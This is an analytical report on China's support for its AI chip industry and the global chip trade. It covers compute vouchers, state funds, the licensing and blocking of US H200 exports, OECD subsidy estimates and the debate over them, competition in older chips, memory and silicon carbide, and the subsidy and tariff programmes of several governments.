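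*Full Stack* (2025), a study by the US research organisation RAND, lists compute vouchers among the tools China uses to support AI companies. When a firm rents computing time, the government pays part of the bill. If a voucher covers 30%, for example, a firm with a bill of 1 million yuan pays 700,000, and the data centre still receives the full amount. The voucher favours Chinese chips only if data centres that use Nvidia chips cannot accept it. In that case, with a 30% voucher, a site with Chinese chips could charge up to 43% more than an Nvidia site for the same work without costing the customer more.

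The state also funds AI developers. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Less than a year later, the government added a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture capital fund that also covers chips, quantum technology and medicine. State investors supplied 82% of the new money that Chinese venture funds raised in 2024, after foreign investors had largely withdrawn.

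These funds increase overall demand for compute, since developers spend much of their capital on it. On their own, the funds do little for Huawei, because a developer that can rent Nvidia chips will usually prefer them.

### How sales pay for the next chip

Designing a processor costs the same whether the company sells a few thousand chips or a million. If a design and its software cost 2 billion yuan, a company that sells 20,000 chips has to recover 100,000 yuan on each, which is most of the price of an Ascend 910B. If it sells 200,000, it has to recover only 10,000 yuan on each. A guaranteed market therefore makes it worth starting a design that would lose money in open competition. Early customers also find faults in the software, and their orders give the foundry more wafers to learn from.

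Cambricon shows how quickly guaranteed demand can change a company. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was nearly 2.9 billion yuan ($403 million), more than 40 times that of a year earlier, and it made a net profit of 1.04 billion yuan, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Конкурент Nvidia. Доходи китайського виробника чипів Cambricon зросли у понад 40 разів*. The company said it was developing its own software and the next generation of chips. It still had far less to spend than Nvidia, whose revenue in one quarter that year was about 220 times Cambricon's quarterly average.

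Even with guaranteed revenue, Chinese chip companies cannot buy more manufacturing capacity than exists. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research firm, forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, up 136%, but expected low yields to limit their share of the world market.

### What the United States licensed

In December 2025, while Beijing was writing these rules, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, but it has almost six times the processing power of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China.

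BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 and attached conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The company's sales to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before they went to China.

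The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026. Between December and May, Nvidia and AMD had asked to export more than 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, which are equivalent chips. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, by 11 May. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 21 of the 54 applications, refused one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing the rest. The returned applications included five to send more than 1.1 million chips to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

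| Buyer | Chips licensed by 11 May 2026 | Added to the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 150,000 | – |
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | – |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The list names companies that the US Defense Department accuses of links to China's military, but it does not forbid exports to them. Critics in Congress stressed that four listed companies received 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. But only Tencent, which received 17%, was on the list when BIS decided. The Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February and then withdrawn that version, as Eastland and Ford explained in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

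BIS seems to have considered the size of each order. It approved everything Tencent, Baidu and BYD asked for, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba.

### Two companies with empty offices

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, alleged that two companies named in the applications, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, were fronts for smuggling. "Both are fake companies," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). A front could pass licensed chips on to a company that BIS would have refused.

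New York Times reporters visited both companies' offices and found them empty, and nobody there had heard of the firms, according to Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that corporate records also connect New Matrix's owners to a private equity firm that Washington restricted in 2024. Many of Nvidia's applications named the two firms as possible installers of the servers in data centres. Nvidia says that all its shipments were legal and authorised by the government.

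An empty office is weak evidence of smuggling, since a company can work from another address, and the records do not show how many of the approved chips reached China. It is better evidence about BIS's checks, because every application stated that the risk of diversion was low, and visiting the address would have given BIS reason to doubt that for these two.

### What China let in

The Chinese government had blocked American chips before. In August 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Beijing told companies to stop buying the chips over security concerns, and about 700,000 sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

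Beijing did much the same with the H200. In January 2026, the same week Washington formally approved the sales, Chinese officials told customs agents to block the chips and told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called it "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each.

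Officials gave no reason at the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that Beijing was protecting its chip industry. Chinese authorities have also cited cybersecurity, and the requirement to test each chip in the United States added to their fear of tampering. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing believed that Washington was desperate to sell and would make concessions in return for import approvals. These motives are compatible, and each is a reason to approve imports slowly and in small numbers.

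In late January the Chinese government approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but with conditions so restrictive that the companies did not place orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Officials had discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones. A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). None of the licensed chips had shipped by 11 May.

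Beijing relented slightly in July, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent soon received about 10,000 each. The NDRC approves every purchase, and most of the chips that a company has an American licence for must stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

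In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping these products there, including those BIS had approved, and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and Congress was examining the company's dealings with China.

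| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD ask to export, December 2025–May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approves by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing reportedly considered allowing, July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026, at $27,000 a chip | About 89,000 |
| Received by each of several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 |

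The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. It is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia still owned most of them or the sources' count is too high.

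A licensed chip reaches a Chinese data centre only if both Washington and Beijing agree, so the stricter government sets the quantity, and for most of 2026 that was Beijing. The number of chips the United States licensed, 879,868, therefore greatly overstates how much compute China gained from American policy. But if the stockpile in Hong Kong is real, Beijing could quickly admit those chips to the mainland, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping would not prevent that.

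### What the mandates cost Chinese developers

According to IFP, an H200 has about 32% more processing power than an Ascend 910C. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would then have as much processing power as about 790,000 Ascend chips, more than the roughly 750,000 that Huawei could reportedly make in 2026. On these numbers, Beijing was keeping out processing power equal to about a year of Huawei's production.

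The figure for Huawei comes from a leaked transcript, described by Tom's Hardware, of a May 2026 meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. According to the transcript, Liang wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a new model but received 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek had also tried repeatedly to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but the attempts failed, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running finished models.

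RAND found in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. It described Chinese alternatives to American AI software as too immature to replace it fully. Beijing is paying Moore Threads and Denglin Technology to develop substitutes for CUDA. The mandates also help indirectly, because engineers who have to use Chinese software have a reason to improve it.

Some public buyers meet the requirement without using the chips they buy. An executive at a state-owned financial company told the Financial Times in late 2025 that it had set aside 100 million yuan ($14 million) that year for approved Chinese AI chips, and that most of them were unused. At $16,000 each, the budget would buy about 875 chips. The company had built its trading models on Nvidia hardware, and moving them to Huawei's would take a lot of work. It is unclear from one executive's account how common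 this is, but a Chinese policymaker told the newspaper that such reluctance was typical of the transition and that growing pains were unavoidable.

Leaving chips idle is wasteful when other companies are short of them. The 875 chips would have increased DeepSeek's allocation by about 5%. RAND judged parts of China's AI policy wasteful, citing the inefficient allocation of chips among companies as an example. The government is trying to correct this with a national network that pools computing power from public and private data centres. RAND nevertheless concluded that state support would, on the whole, help Chinese companies compete, mainly by giving talent and capital to a sector that was already strong.

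The investment funds also waste money. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, and that money has arrived faster than the industry can absorb it. She sees this as a normal result of a strategy that China also used for solar panels and electric cars, in which the state finances many companies and expects most to fail. The comparison is imperfect, because failed AI developers have also used up scarce compute.

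### Do American sales slow Huawei?

Trump argued that selling H200s to China would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the sales would discourage Chinese companies from trying to catch up with Nvidia's best designs. On this view, Nvidia's sales in China take revenue that Huawei would have used to develop its next chip.

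IFP disagreed that selling American chips to China would hold back Huawei. It expected Beijing to maintain demand for Chinese chips through procurement mandates whatever the United States sold, and expected Huawei to sell everything it could make because Chinese factories produce far fewer chips than Chinese buyers want. American chips would therefore add to China's compute and take almost no sales from Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that Huawei's apparent progress came from Taiwanese and Korean components it had obtained illegally, so it was a weaker rival than it seemed.

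Market shares are a partial test. The 2022 figure below is Nvidia's own. The others come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Cambricon | All AI chips shipped in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
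| 2022 | 95% | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 55% (2.2 million) | 20% (812,000) | 3% (116,000) | About 4 million |
| January–June 2026 | 34% (678,000) | 28% (572,000) | 5% (about 100,000) | 2 million |

IDC counts chips without adjusting for their computing power. Its 2025 total for Huawei is higher than other estimates of Ascend output, perhaps because it includes smaller processors. Nvidia has described its share in China as zero. It had earned nothing from H200s there by May 2026, so the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted were probably weaker models or had arrived through unofficial channels, though IDC did not say which.

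At first sight, the figures support Trump's argument. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a 44% drop, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. Cambricon's boom also began in early 2025, before Beijing put its rules in writing, when American restrictions were already pushing companies to look for alternatives. The shortage of Nvidia chips does seem to have brought customers to Chinese designers.

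But this does not show that selling H200s would have taken those customers back. Washington allowed the sales in December 2025, but over the next six months Huawei and Cambricon gained share because Beijing kept the H200s out. If DeepSeek could get only 16,000 of the 200,000 Huawei chips it wanted, an H200 would have filled an order that Huawei could not. The reply to Trump is therefore the stronger argument while Huawei is short of chips, which Liang estimates will be until about 2029. In December 2025, though, IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s because Beijing had not restricted them, and Beijing did so within weeks.

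Controlled imports may even help the switch to Chinese chips. FDD (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that limited H200 purchases relieve China's shortage and give it time to move to domestic designs. Consistent with this, Beijing approves H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wants companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. Chinese sales are growing fastest in specialised AI chips other than graphics processors. Shipments of these chips rose nearly 80% in the first half of 2026, and four Chinese companies, including Huawei and Cambricon, supplied 95% of them.

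The argument for selling H200s to China is stronger on software. Engineers who train models on H200s keep writing for CUDA, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei later. But this effect grows with the number of H200s in use, which Beijing controls.

A larger test of this policy may be coming. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, for over $35 billion. That is three-quarters as many chips as all suppliers shipped in China in 2025. The cards are likely to be more useful for running models than for training them, so they would compete for the work Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips. Chinese companies need their government's approval to import the cards.

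## Subsidies and competition in the world chip market

China's procurement rules affect who sells AI chips inside the country. Its spending on chip factories also affects companies and buyers elsewhere, because ordinary chips trade on a world market and a new factory in one country can lower prices for every maker.

### How a subsidy reaches foreign firms

Suppose chipmakers worldwide sell 100 million units of a simple chip a year at $1 each, and that buyers take about 0.5% more chips when the price drops 1%. A government then pays for a factory that adds 10 million chips a year. Buyers will take the extra chips only if the price falls to about 83 cents. An unsubsidised rival that makes 40 million chips a year at 80 cents each sees its yearly profit drop from $8 million to about $1 million, which leaves little for research or its next factory. If the price falls below 80 cents, the rival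 loses money on every chip and may eventually close. Buyers save about $17 million a year on the chips they would have bought anyway.

The effect is smaller if rivals cut their own output. During a shortage, the new factory may simply fill orders that nobody else could.

Added capacity is the best-documented step in how subsidies affect competition. China's share of the market for 28–65-nanometre chips rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). World capacity for older chips grew by 41.6% over the same period. If both figures describe roughly the same chips, China's capacity grew to about two and a half times its 2020 level, while other countries' capacity grew by about 18% and made up a minority of the total growth.

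Evidence that subsidies expand capacity is weaker in other industries. The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) found that subsidised firms did not invest more relative to their existing plant. In steel, the OECD linked steady grants of $1 million a year to 5,000–15,000 extra tonnes of capacity in non-member economies, but to none in OECD countries. These studies leave out government share purchases, which paid for much of China's chip capacity, so they could miss the effect of state support where it is strongest.

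The claim that subsidized chipmakers cut prices is mostly an inference. The OECD found that subsidies did not make firms more productive or immediately more profitable, and reasoned that recipients probably won customers by lowering prices or deterring rivals from investing. It did not measure prices. Its tests of research spending gave inconsistent results and covered the subsidized firms, not their competitors. The claim that subsidies leave rivals with less money for research therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of how lower profit margins would shrink their budgets.

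Of the effects of subsidies on competition, the exit of firms takes longest to appear. In most of the industries the OECD studied, sales did not become concentrated in fewer firms. But the ten largest chip companies changed a great deal over 40 years. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) lists three Japanese companies among them in 1980, five in 1990 and none in 2020. Japanese firms had tax breaks and easy credit from affiliated banks, which let them expand through downturns when American rivals could not. The United States responded by threatening tariffs, and in 1986 Japan agreed to limit its chip exports. Prices steadied, which made it profitable for South Korean and Taiwanese companies, which also had state support, to enter the market.

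### How the OECD arrived at 60%

In June, the OECD (2026) published a database of 525 firms in 15 industries. These firms received $108 billion in subsidies in 2024, or 1.3% of their revenue. The OECD attributed about 22% of expanding firms' market-share gains to subsidies. For Chinese firms, the figure was nearly 60%.

Nobody can observe these percentages directly. The OECD calculated them in two steps:

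predicted change in market share = β × (the firm's subsidies as a percentage of revenue − the average for its industry)

share explained by subsidies = predicted change ÷ actual change

The value of β comes from the 2025 paper, which used an earlier version of the data covering 482 firms. An additional subsidy worth 1% of a firm's revenue raised its share of the world market by an estimated 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. That is a large effect for this market, where half of all yearly changes in market share are smaller than 0.123 points.

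Governments may prefer to subsidise firms that are already growing, so the OECD used two methods to allow for this. One uses only variation in subsidies that should be unrelated to the firm's own performance. The other weights firms so that heavily and lightly subsidised ones are similar in other respects. The OECD found a positive effect with both methods.

The size of the effect is much less certain. For example, a chipmaker could have subsidies 8 percentage points above its industry's average and gain 1.5 points of market share in a year. With the lowest estimate of β, subsidies would account for 0.32 points of that gain, or 21%. With the highest, they would account for 1.04 points, or 69%. If the OECD's 59% for Chinese firms is based on the highest estimate, the lowest would give about 18%.

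The 22% and 59% figures also aren't directly comparable. The 22% covers only firms that gained market share, whatever their country, while the 59% covers all the Chinese firms in the data, including those that lost share. Counting only firms that gained share raises the actual gain and so lowers the percentage that subsidies explain. The figures therefore don't show that subsidies account for nearly three times as much of Chinese firms' growth as of successful firms' growth elsewhere.

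The OECD's figures count sales at home as well as abroad, so they don't measure exports, although BOFIT's *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026) describes the 60% that way. Most Chinese firms grew mainly at home, but chip firms were among the exceptions and gained more abroad. Barriers to foreign sellers in China could also account for some of the growth. The weighting method controls for anything that affects all of a region's firms in one industry in a given year, but the other method generally does not.

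Neither percentage is specific to chips. When the OECD tested grants, tax relief and cheap loans separately, most of the results were not statistically significant, so the study does not show which kind of support won the customers.

### The Chinese objections

Zhu and Guo, of the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank, object that the OECD's data include only 147 Chinese firms. They instead examined the accounts of more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies. But a small number of firms is not a serious defect if they do most of the selling, and the OECD chose the largest firms in each industry, which together account for at least two-thirds of world sales or capacity.

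Zhu and Guo's objection about interest rates is stronger. The OECD counted subsidies to Chinese firms worth 2.4% of their revenue between 2005 and 2024, and cheap loans made up 1.6 percentage points of that. The OECD judges whether a loan was cheap by comparing its interest rate with China's loan prime rate, a reference rate for bank lending, plus a premium for the borrower's risk. Zhu and Guo point out that 48.8% of loans in March 2026 had rates below the loan prime rate. The prime rate is therefore closer to an average than to the lowest rate available to safe borrowers, and adding a risk premium to it makes ordinary loans look subsidised.

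Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, tested how much the starting rate matters, using 147 large listed companies and a simplified version of the OECD's formula. The estimated loan subsidy was 5.65 times as large with the loan prime rate as with the rate at which Chinese banks lend to each other, and 16.68 times as large as with the yield on government bonds. Dividing the OECD's 1.6 points of loan subsidy by these ratios would cut the total subsidy from 2.4% of revenue to about 1.1% or 0.9%. Li, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned that the full OECD estimate would not shrink by the same multiples. Even so, much of the gap between China and North America, where subsidies came to 1.2% of revenue in 2024, may depend on the choice of starting rate.

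However, the critics have not shown that the average Chinese loan is free of subsidy. State banks dominate lending, and if they charge risky companies nearly the same rate as safe ones, state policy partly determines the average rate.

The argument over loans matters less for chips than for steel or aluminium. The OECD found that technology companies receive relatively little support through cheap loans, because they raise more of their money by selling shares. Zhu and Guo treat share sales as evidence that companies do not rely on the state, and report that fast-growing companies with large factories raised 60% of their outside money this way between 2019 and 2025. In the chip industry, though, the buyer has often been the Big Fund or a city government, and neither side counts these purchases as support. By Zhu and Guo's test, the money Hefei put into the memory maker CXMT would show that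 the company did not rely on the state.

Zhu and Guo also argue from the timing of subsidies. SMIC's subsidies fell from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025 while the company grew, and subsidies to all listed firms fell 22.6% from their 2022 peak. This suggests that established companies need less help than before. But the decline does little to explain how they became established, and Zhu and Guo acknowledge that SMIC's subsidy in 2018 was more than three times its net profit. A factory that the state helped to build in 2018 can still be taking customers from a Taiwanese rival in 2026.

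The point that two-thirds of Chinese subsidies go to older industries is not relevant to competition in chips, because foreign foundries compete with SMIC, not with companies in those industries.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has called the OECD's definitions loose and its sampling biased. No detailed OECD reply was public by early December 2026. The OECD's finding that subsidies help firms gain market share holds up under several methods, but the 60% figure is too sensitive to its assumptions to measure harm.

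### Older logic chips

Older chips, usually defined as those made with 28-nanometre or larger processes, made up 88% of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 and 40% of their value. They control car windows, power supplies and radio links. TrendForce estimated that China made 34% of them in 2024. The estimate that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips covers only the most advanced chips in this group.

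Foreign foundries' accounts are consistent with subsidised capacity pushing down prices. The gross margin of UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes mostly older chips, fell from about 45% in 2022 to 33% in 2024. Yearly revenue at GlobalFoundries, a similar American foundry, fell from $8.1 billion to about $6.8 billion over the same period. SMIC, which is backed by state shareholders, kept expanding even though its margin fell further, from 38% to 18%.

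Prices would have fallen even without subsidies, because customers had overbought during the pandemic and spent 2023 using up their stocks. The technology trade group CCIA (2025) argued that, besides price, buyers value being close to China's engineers, suppliers and assembly plants, an advantage that trade measures cannot easily move elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) compared China's approach to chips with its record in steel, solar panels and batteries, where excess capacity led to price undercutting and dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the home price).

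Prices for some older chips have since started to rise. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that foundries planned to charge 5–20% more for work on eight-inch wafers, which are used to make many power chips, as TSMC and Samsung cut that capacity. Both companies cut it because they had more profitable uses for their money, not because subsidised rivals drove them out. But with fewer foreign suppliers, Chinese factories have more influence over the price.

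### Memory

In memory chips, subsidised Chinese supply has mostly relieved a shortage. CXMT doubled its share of the DRAM market in under a year. By 2025, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed company in Wuhan, had roughly a tenth of the market for NAND flash, the chips that store data when the power is off. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to nearly double in the first quarter of 2026, so buyers had good reason to want more suppliers.

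CXMT's revenue that quarter was about $7.5 billion, so if its share was 8%, the world DRAM market was about $94 billion. Without CXMT, the price would have been about 18% higher, assuming that its rivals could not have made more chips and that buyers respond to price as in the example of the simple chip. Buyers would then have paid Samsung, SK hynix and Micron roughly $16 billion more for the same chips over those three months. CXMT sells mostly in China, but a phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more of Samsung's output for customers elsewhere.

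The rivals lost that extra revenue but were still very profitable, with SK hynix's operating margin at 80%. SK hynix and Micron both lost billions of dollars in the 2023 slump. CXMT's expansion made that slump slightly worse, but its market share was too small to have caused it.

China's exports of integrated circuits rose 96.1% in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). This figure overstates the gains of subsidised Chinese companies, because prices rose steeply over the period and the total includes chips that Samsung and SK hynix make in their Chinese factories.

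The history of Korean chipmakers suggests how long a subsidy's effects can last. Samsung and Hyundai received subsidised credit when they entered the memory market. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Micron persuaded the United States to impose duties to offset Korean subsidies, and it and its affiliates obtained similar duties in Japan and the European Union. Hyundai's memory business is now SK hynix, a main supplier of high-bandwidth memory. Buyers in 2026 would be worse off if the company had closed, although its competitors had a reasonable complaint in 2003.

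The memory market also shows the danger of having too few suppliers. Samsung, Hynix and Infineon pleaded guilty in 2004 and 2005 to fixing memory prices, when four companies dominated the market. A subsidised newcomer makes it harder for suppliers to keep prices fixed.

### Silicon carbide

The case that subsidised supply hurt a rival is strongest in silicon carbide. This compound withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, so manufacturers use it for power chips in electric cars, radar and industrial equipment. Wolfspeed, an American company, pioneered the wafers these chips are built on. By TrendForce's count, Wolfspeed still had 33.7% of the market for the main type of wafer in 2024, but two Chinese companies, TankeBlue and SICC, had 17% each. The price of a six-inch wafer in China fell below $500 that year, close to the cost of making it.

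Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025 and emerged three months later with about 70% less debt. Low Chinese prices were one cause. The company had also borrowed heavily to build factories in New York and North Carolina, production there grew slowly, and carmakers bought fewer power chips than it had expected. The US government had offered it a $750 million grant in October 2024 but had not paid it by the time the company filed.

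Infineon, a German maker of power chips, signed supply contracts with TankeBlue and SICC in 2023. The cheap wafers that hurt an American supplier therefore lowered costs for a European chipmaker. How much state money lowered their price is harder to establish, since Chinese wafer makers may also have lower costs for power, labour and equipment.

### The American tariff case

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating China's support for older chips on 23 December 2024. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 23 December 2025, USTR found China's practices "actionable" and set a new tariff at 0%.

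A US tariff on Chinese chips will rise on 23 June 2027. According to its *Notice of Action* (2025), USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days before, by 24 May. The increase will come on top of an existing 50% tariff. The delay gives Washington time to seek a trade deal with Beijing.

USTR based its finding largely on China's plans. It counted more than 100 since about 2000, with over 170 numerical targets, and cited an aim of taking 56% of chip sales abroad and 80% at home. Such targets are good evidence of intent, but Chinese planners have often missed them. The notice also refers to lost sales and underinvestment in the United States but quantifies neither.

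Although the investigation focused on older chips, the tariff has no technology threshold. Its product list includes processors, memory, diodes, transistors and the doped wafers used to make them. The tariff would therefore also apply to CXMT's memory.

The tariff on Chinese chips does not apply to chips that arrive inside finished goods. Suppose a $400 appliance contains $5 of Chinese chips. If an American factory imports the chips and assembles the appliance, the existing 50% tariff adds $2.50 to its costs. If a foreign factory assembles it, the chip tariff adds nothing. This difference is a reason to move assembly out of the United States, and a higher rate from 2027 would widen it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require tariffs on the Chinese chips inside other products, though customs officers would then have to know which chips are on each circuit board.

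### What other governments pay for

The OECD found that government support in China relies heavily on cheap loans, while Europe prefers grants and Japan, South Korea and the United States lean towards tax relief. All of them have added large chip programmes since 2021. The amounts below are what governments had announced by the end of 2025.

| Programme | Amount and main instrument | Results |
|---|---|---|
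| US CHIPS Act (2022) | $39 billion for factories, mostly grants; a tax credit of 25% of the cost of a plant, raised to 35% for 2026 | TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona; its second plant there should start in 2027 |
| Japan: TSMC's Kumamoto site | Grants of up to 1.2 trillion yen (about $8 billion) for two plants | The first plant has made 12–28-nanometre chips since late 2024 |
| Japan: Rapidus, a new foundry | About 1.7 trillion yen ($11 billion), mainly research funding | Working 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025; volume production planned for 2027 |
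| South Korea | 33 trillion won ($23 billion), largely cheap loans; separate tax credits | Samsung and SK hynix are expanding, but both led the memory market beforehand |
| EU Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion of public and private money by 2030; member states give the grants | €5 billion for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden; Intel cancelled a larger one in Magdeburg |
| India | 760 billion rupees ($10 billion); the central government pays up to half of a project's cost | Ten approved projects, mostly packaging and testing; a foundry for older chips is under construction |

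An advanced factory costs about $20 billion to build and equip, according to Bown and Wang, so none of these programmes could pay for many outright. They work by influencing where companies build. The 35% American tax credit would be worth $7 billion for a $20 billion plant that qualified in full. TSMC's $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona covered about 10% of a planned $65 billion investment. In March 2025, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States without any new grants. The tax credit and the tariff threat may therefore have done more than the grants to attract investment.

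Europe's results are the weakest relative to its own target. The EU wanted 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that it was heading for 11.7%. Rapidus is the riskiest investment, because it has to go from test transistors to a competitive factory in about two years and win customers who now use TSMC. Kumamoto has been a safer investment, since TSMC already knew how to make the chips, and Sony and Denso, a Toyota supplier, had invested in the plant. But the plant adds capacity in older chips, a market in which governments complain about Chinese overcapacity.

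### A subsidy race

Subsidies can cancel each other out. A company might be able to build a factory for $20 billion in one country or $21 billion in another. If the second country offers a $1.5 billion subsidy, the first has to offer a little over $500 million to keep the project. The factory is then built where it would have been without subsidies, the world has no more chips, and the first country's taxpayers have given that money to the company.

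There is some evidence of a subsidy race between governments. The 2025 OECD paper cites research finding that governments were more likely to introduce subsidies for an industry when others had already done so. According to BOFIT, solar-panel makers in OECD countries received larger subsidies relative to sales than their Chinese rivals in 2023 and 2024, because Western governments wanted to reduce their dependence on China. Such a race can end in overcapacity. Solar capacity grew far beyond demand, and in 2024 manufacturers suffered falling revenue, large losses and job cuts.

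Unlike solar panels, most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a blockade could stop production. Paying to move a factory may therefore be worthwhile even if the move adds no capacity, and the $500 million in the example is then a form of insurance. This argument is much weaker for older chips, which many countries already make.

Governments could more easily limit a subsidy race if they knew what others were spending. World Trade Organization rules require members to report their subsidies each year, but 70% reported nothing in 2025.

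The United States has begun to respond to its allies' support with tariffs too. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on nearly all goods from 14 economies whose policies, it said, had created excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed main rate is 15% for the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and 20% for China, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The rate for China could rise to 40% if talks fail, and hearings begin on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Some products will be exempt, but if chips are not, American buyers will pay more for chips from factories that Japan and South Korea helped to fund.

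Those buyers benefit most from other countries' subsidies. When Beijing or Tokyo covers part of a factory's cost and chip prices fall, a carmaker in Ohio or a phone company in India pays less. The OECD accepts that consumers gain in the short term, but expects less innovation and competition later if weaker firms displace stronger ones. The OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* found that steelmakers with more grants and cheap loans tended to gain market share even when they were less productive.

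Cheap supply can also stop suddenly. In October 2025, after the Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, China blocked exports of the chips Nexperia packages there. Each chip cost very little, but Honda had to cut production in North America for lack of them. A buyer can protect itself by placing some orders with a second supplier, though it gives up part of the saving. Few companies have enough reason to do so, because each would pay the full extra cost while its competitors also benefited from the second supplier's survival.

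### Export controls and the glut in older chips

American policy has caused some of China's spending on older chips. State-funded foundries that cannot buy the most advanced tools can still buy most of the equipment for older chips, so the money they spent on foreign tools in 2024 went largely into plants for those chips. The CHIPS Act also steers foreign companies toward making older chips in China, because companies that accept its money may not make chips below 28 nanometres there for ten years.

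Export controls cannot be the whole explanation, because China's share of 28–65-nanometre chips was already rising before October 2022, and its industrial policy treats both 28-nanometre chips and silicon carbide as advanced technologies to encourage. Without the controls, China would probably have built many of the same factories along with more advanced ones. The controls then increased the amount of money available for permitted investments.

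Subsidies for older chips may also help firms make more advanced ones. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that successive generations of chips share up to 80% of their technology, so engineers who run a 28-nanometre production line learn much of what they need to make the next generation.

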